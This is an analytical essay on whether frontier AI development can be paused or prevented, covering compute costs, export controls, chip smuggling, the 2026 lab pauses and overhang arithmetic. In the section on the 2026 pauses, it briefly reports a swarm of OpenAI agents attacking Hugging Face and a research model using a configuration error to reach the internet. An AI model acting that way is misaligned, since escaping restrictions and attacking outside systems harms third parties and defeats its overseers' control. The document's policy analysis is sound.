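Anthropic says it competes at the frontier partly to show rivals that safer practices are possible. The blogger Zvi objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's example also encourages those rivals to race.

Falling costs bring in more competitors. If price-performance improves 1.49-fold a year and better methods cut the compute needed threefold a year, the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls about 4.5-fold a year. A model that cost $1 billion to train would cost about $50 million two years later and $11 million after three. Suppose n organizations can afford it and each independently holds back with probability q. Then

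chance that all hold back = q^n

If each organization independently has a 90% chance of holding back (q = 0.9), the chance that all of them do is 59% for five organizations and 12% for 20. Real decisions aren't independent, though. A law can restrain every company at once, and if one company defects, the rest may stop holding back too.

### Readings of history

Technological determinism is the stronger view that technology follows its own logic, whatever people choose. Fisher and Severini trace its use in forecasts of superhuman machines to a habit of extrapolation older than computers. In 1904 the historian Henry Adams generalized the doubling rate of coal extraction into a "Law of Acceleration". He later extended it to human thought and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Vinge and Kurzweil later generalized from microchips in much the same way.

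Fisher and Severini argue that people disagree about AI's future largely because they read the history of technology differently. Some think a trend over centuries, or even since the Big Bang, is good evidence about the next few decades, while others refuse to forecast more than about ten years ahead. People also disagree about whether innovations will keep ahead of the bottlenecks that a more complex economy creates. Progress accelerates if innovations grow faster than bottlenecks and stagnates if they grow more slowly, and no experiment can settle which will happen.

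Critics of inevitability, like its defenders, have made wrong forecasts by extrapolating from past data. In 2005 Theodore Modis fitted an S-curve to data on internet use and expected use to level off at around 72% of the population. In the United States, it has since passed 90%.

One study that Fisher and Severini cite found that research productivity halves about every 13 years, so steady progress requires doubling research effort in the same period. This supports the view that growth depends on choices, because someone has to decide to fund the extra research.

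The growth of compute depends on many separate decisions. A memory maker approves a factory, a lender buys a data center's bonds, a county grants a building permit, and a board agrees to spend more than last year. The outcome can still be predictable, because one refusal often changes little. If one bank turns down a loan, another may make it, but a refusal matters when nobody else can take the refuser's place.

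Fisher and Severini add that belief in inevitability intensifies the race to build advanced AI. If advanced AI does become inevitable, they write, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to believe that it was. Belief could plausibly increase spending, which depends on expectations, but it can't make a training method work.

### Technologies that people held back

Scientists in Scotland cloned a sheep from an adult cell in 1996, and in 2018 a Chinese team announced that it had cloned monkeys with the same basic technique. Nobody has credibly reported the birth of a cloned human. Many countries ban human cloning, and most scientists condemn it. But it also offers almost no profit or military advantage, so few people have had much reason to break the bans, whereas each improvement in AI brings in revenue.

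Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison because states want them badly. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Nine have them today. Treaties and security guarantees helped limit their spread, and so did the difficulty of making enriched uranium and plutonium, which takes large plants that inspectors can find. AI chips also come from large factories, but the chips have many ordinary uses, and a trained model is a file that a thief can copy.

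The nuclear case also concerns the spread of a weapon that already existed. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the United States did. Most countries' restraint afterward was a great achievement, but it would not count against the inevitability argument, which requires only that one country succeed in building the technology.

### Who controls the chips

A refusal by TSMC, ASML or the three main memory makers would be hard to get around. Ownership of the chips is also concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

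AI computing power is also concentrated geographically. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. The estimate is based on customs records and includes the chips China makes. The earlier *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, which counted known machines instead of shipments, found 75% in the United States and 15% in China.

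A chip shortage gives more power to whoever controls the chips. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that chip production has become the limiting factor in AI computing, which gives the United States more say over where each chip goes. IFP, another think tank, adds that exporting an H200 to China now deprives the United States of more computing power than China gains, because the same factories could have made a newer chip.

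Both arguments are about who gets the chips. When factories sell everything they can make, a chip denied to China goes to another buyer, and the world's total compute stays about the same. If factories use that capacity to make a newer chip instead, the total rises. Export controls therefore do little to weaken the premise that total compute keeps growing.

The United States could slow the total considerably by restricting its own companies. How long that would hold back advanced AI depends on everyone else. If American capacity stopped growing and China's kept growing 2.5-fold a year, China would catch up after

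ln(72 / 10) / ln(2.5) ≈ 2.2 years

China probably couldn't grow that fast alone. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. American companies could move their data centers abroad, so a limit on chips wherever they are used would work better than a limit on American sites. The US government could enforce much of it because American companies design most of the chips.

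### What export controls have achieved

The US Commerce Department first restricted exports of advanced AI chips in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with them. China imported almost $18 billion worth, equivalent to about 220,000 H100s, before the United States began requiring export licenses for the H20 in April 2025. The United States lifted that restriction in July, but China then limited imports.

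Official sales have since almost stopped. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that Nvidia's revenue from Chinese data centers was near zero by August 2026. Huawei had already overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. That comparison uses rated speed, which may overstate how well Huawei's chips perform in practice.

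Smugglers have filled part of the gap. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that they had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's total compute.

Epoch AI estimated this number in two ways. It first added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Almost half of these come from one case, in which prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips. After adjusting for doubtful allegations and undetected smuggling, it estimated about 530,000. It also multiplied the number of sellers on China's gray market by the number of chips each might sell, which gave about 700,000.

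The agreement offers limited reassurance because the inputs are so uncertain. Epoch AI assumes, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, that investigators have detected about a quarter of the smuggling, but it allows for anything from 10% to 80%. Trade records do support the claim that smuggling is large-scale. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, examined six months of records and thinks its count of diverted chips is almost certainly too low.

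Chinese developers can also use chips without importing them. Fortune (2025) cites a report that engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives of data, planning to train models on Nvidia chips there and take the models home. Renting chips abroad has generally been legal. In November 2026 the Commerce Department said it would restrict shipments of advanced chips to Southeast Asia, and a bill before Congress would let the department regulate remote access.

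The other bills would give Congress more power over export rules, require companies to track advanced chips, and press allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China. After a spy scandal involving Nvidia, House Speaker Mike Johnson saw growing consensus for limits, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quotes the head of an advocacy group, who on December 3 gave at least a couple of these measures up to a 65% chance of passing.

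The controls have probably left China with much less compute than it would have bought, but its models lag by less than its hardware does. China has a seventh of America's compute, and since capacity doubles every nine months, its hardware is about two years behind. If Amodei is right that its models are six to 12 months behind, Chinese developers have closed more than half of that gap, perhaps by renting chips abroad, concentrating the ones they have or learning from published methods.

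### The pauses of 2026

In March 2023 an open letter asked AI developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. No leading developer did. Dario Amodei considered the letter premature, because the models of that time couldn't act as coherent agents or deceive anyone. According to *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026), he had changed his mind by September 2026 because AI systems had begun to help build their successors, and because in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for slower progress so that safety work could keep up.

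OpenAI had already paused some of its work after the attack, stopping research runs in which models could execute code or reach the internet. It says its stronger security requirements caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes a pause, announced in August, in reinforcement learning for OpenAI's latest models intended for release. The company's largest planned run was still on hold in late August, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI later said it restarted the run on August 28.

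In September 2026 one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company paused training of its most capable models. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. Training resumed on October 1 with internet access blocked. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that outside evaluators had found other weaknesses earlier in the year and had not verified OpenAI's fixes. By early December the company was expanding access to a new model, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*.

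A company can therefore stop valuable training at short notice, but OpenAI paused each time because of a specific failure and resumed when it judged that it had done enough. Another pause might be harder to afford. AWP's *OpenAI schafft interne Umsatzziele nicht* relays a report that OpenAI's revenue had not grown since September and was about 20% below its target.

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from text, from November to January at the earliest. He wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. The delay was still in force in early December. Anthropic also put general release of new frontier models on hold until it got better at detecting misuse.

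Outsiders can't easily check the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that only Anthropic knows the original date, and that the company released new models on November 9 and listed its shares ten days later. The blog still accepts that there was some delay, because Anthropic disclosed one in its prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

The delay is also small compared with the recent acceleration. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasts Amodei's appeals with METR's finding that the pace of Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled. If the company made no progress for six weeks and progressed at 1.9 times its old pace for the rest of the year, it would still make about 1.7 times its former annual progress.

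Amodei's proposal for a law could matter more. Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a newly trained frontier model for research on making future models more capable. He wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. If each generation of models helps build the next, then

time per generation = development time + waiting period

If each generation took six months to develop, a 90-day wait would slow the sequence by a third. If AI cut development to two weeks, the same wait would slow it more than sevenfold and allow at most four generations a year. The rule would therefore slow progress most in the case that worries Amodei most, when AI speeds up its own development. Older models could keep working on research during the wait, so the true slowdown would be smaller.

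Such a law would need a regulator that knows enough and resists capture. Brivael Le Pogam, an AI entrepreneur quoted by Freedom Bunker, objects that Amodei says little about how to keep the regulator honest, and that rules aimed at the largest developers let those developers shape them to keep others out. An agreement on pace would also need a metric. Zvi's *AI #197* reports that OpenAI has proposed perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, and has agreed to let some outside evaluators work inside the company.

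The US government hasn't imposed a slower pace on AI development. It was willing to limit China's computing power but not America's, and in September President Trump said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported. Google didn't slow down either, and released four new Gemini models between mid-October and November 18.

### If training stops but chips keep coming

A pause in training may achieve less than its length suggests. Suppose governments banned larger training runs for two years but let companies keep buying chips. Computing capacity would grow about 6.25-fold. If researchers also improved methods threefold a year through small experiments, the first run after the ban could use

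2.5² × 3² ≈ 56 times

as much effective compute as the last one before it. People often call this unused potential an overhang. Developers would make in one step a gain that they would otherwise have spread over several models, leaving less time to find problems along the way.

Without a two-year ban, training compute growing fivefold a year and the same improvement in methods would have given a 225-fold gain over those two years. The first training run after the ban would reach a quarter of that. At the old rate of growth, developers would close this fourfold gap in about six months, so the ban would leave them only about half a year behind.

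These assumptions favor the objection. Some improvements in methods appear only at large scale, so a ban on large runs would slow research too. If methods didn't improve at all during the ban, the jump would be 6.25-fold and developers would end up about 16 months behind. Companies might also buy fewer chips if they couldn't use them for larger models, though they would still need many to serve customers.

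Governments could limit chip sales as well as AI training. If factories sold the same capacity each year, instead of 2.5 times as much as the year before, the total stock of computing capacity would grow only 2.2-fold in two years. If they sold none, the stock would start to shrink within a few years as old chips wore out. Companies would then have to rebuild their capacity when the ban ended, so any jump in AI capabilities would come mainly from better methods.

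Restricting chip production would be easier to enforce than limiting what companies do inside their data centers, because the factories are few and easy to find. It would also be far more expensive, because existing users would go without new chips and chip companies would lose sales that they and their lenders had counted on. The United States would need the cooperation of at least Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands. The bills before Congress in 2026 were much narrower, covering where chips and equipment go and who may use them.

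### Delay and prevention

A delay succeeds if people use the time, for example to secure a model's weights or to test it properly. Prevention has to last as long as advanced AI remains possible to build, and it gets harder as better methods reduce the compute needed. If the compute needed fell by a factor of three each year, a training run that takes all 1.5 million H100-equivalents of Colossus 2 today would need about 25 after ten years. Satellites can find Colossus 2, but 25 H100s would fit in three or four servers, and nobody could search every building in the world for those.

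Methods might improve much more slowly if large-scale research stopped, and they may not have much room left to improve. Even so, a permanent ban that restricted only chips would have to get stricter every year. A lasting ban would probably also have to restrict research, which is harder to monitor than factories, or rely on the kind of widespread lack of interest that has kept people from cloning humans.

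The events of 2026 better support the claim that advanced AI will arrive unless people act to stop it than the claim that nothing can stop it. Companies that had ignored a 2023 call for a six-month pause voluntarily stopped runs in 2026, and one asked Congress to limit the pace of AI development by law. These pauses were short, and none bound a competitor. A lasting limit would need the agreement of at least the United States and China, but US export controls are meant to keep the United States ahead, which gives China little reason to slow down.
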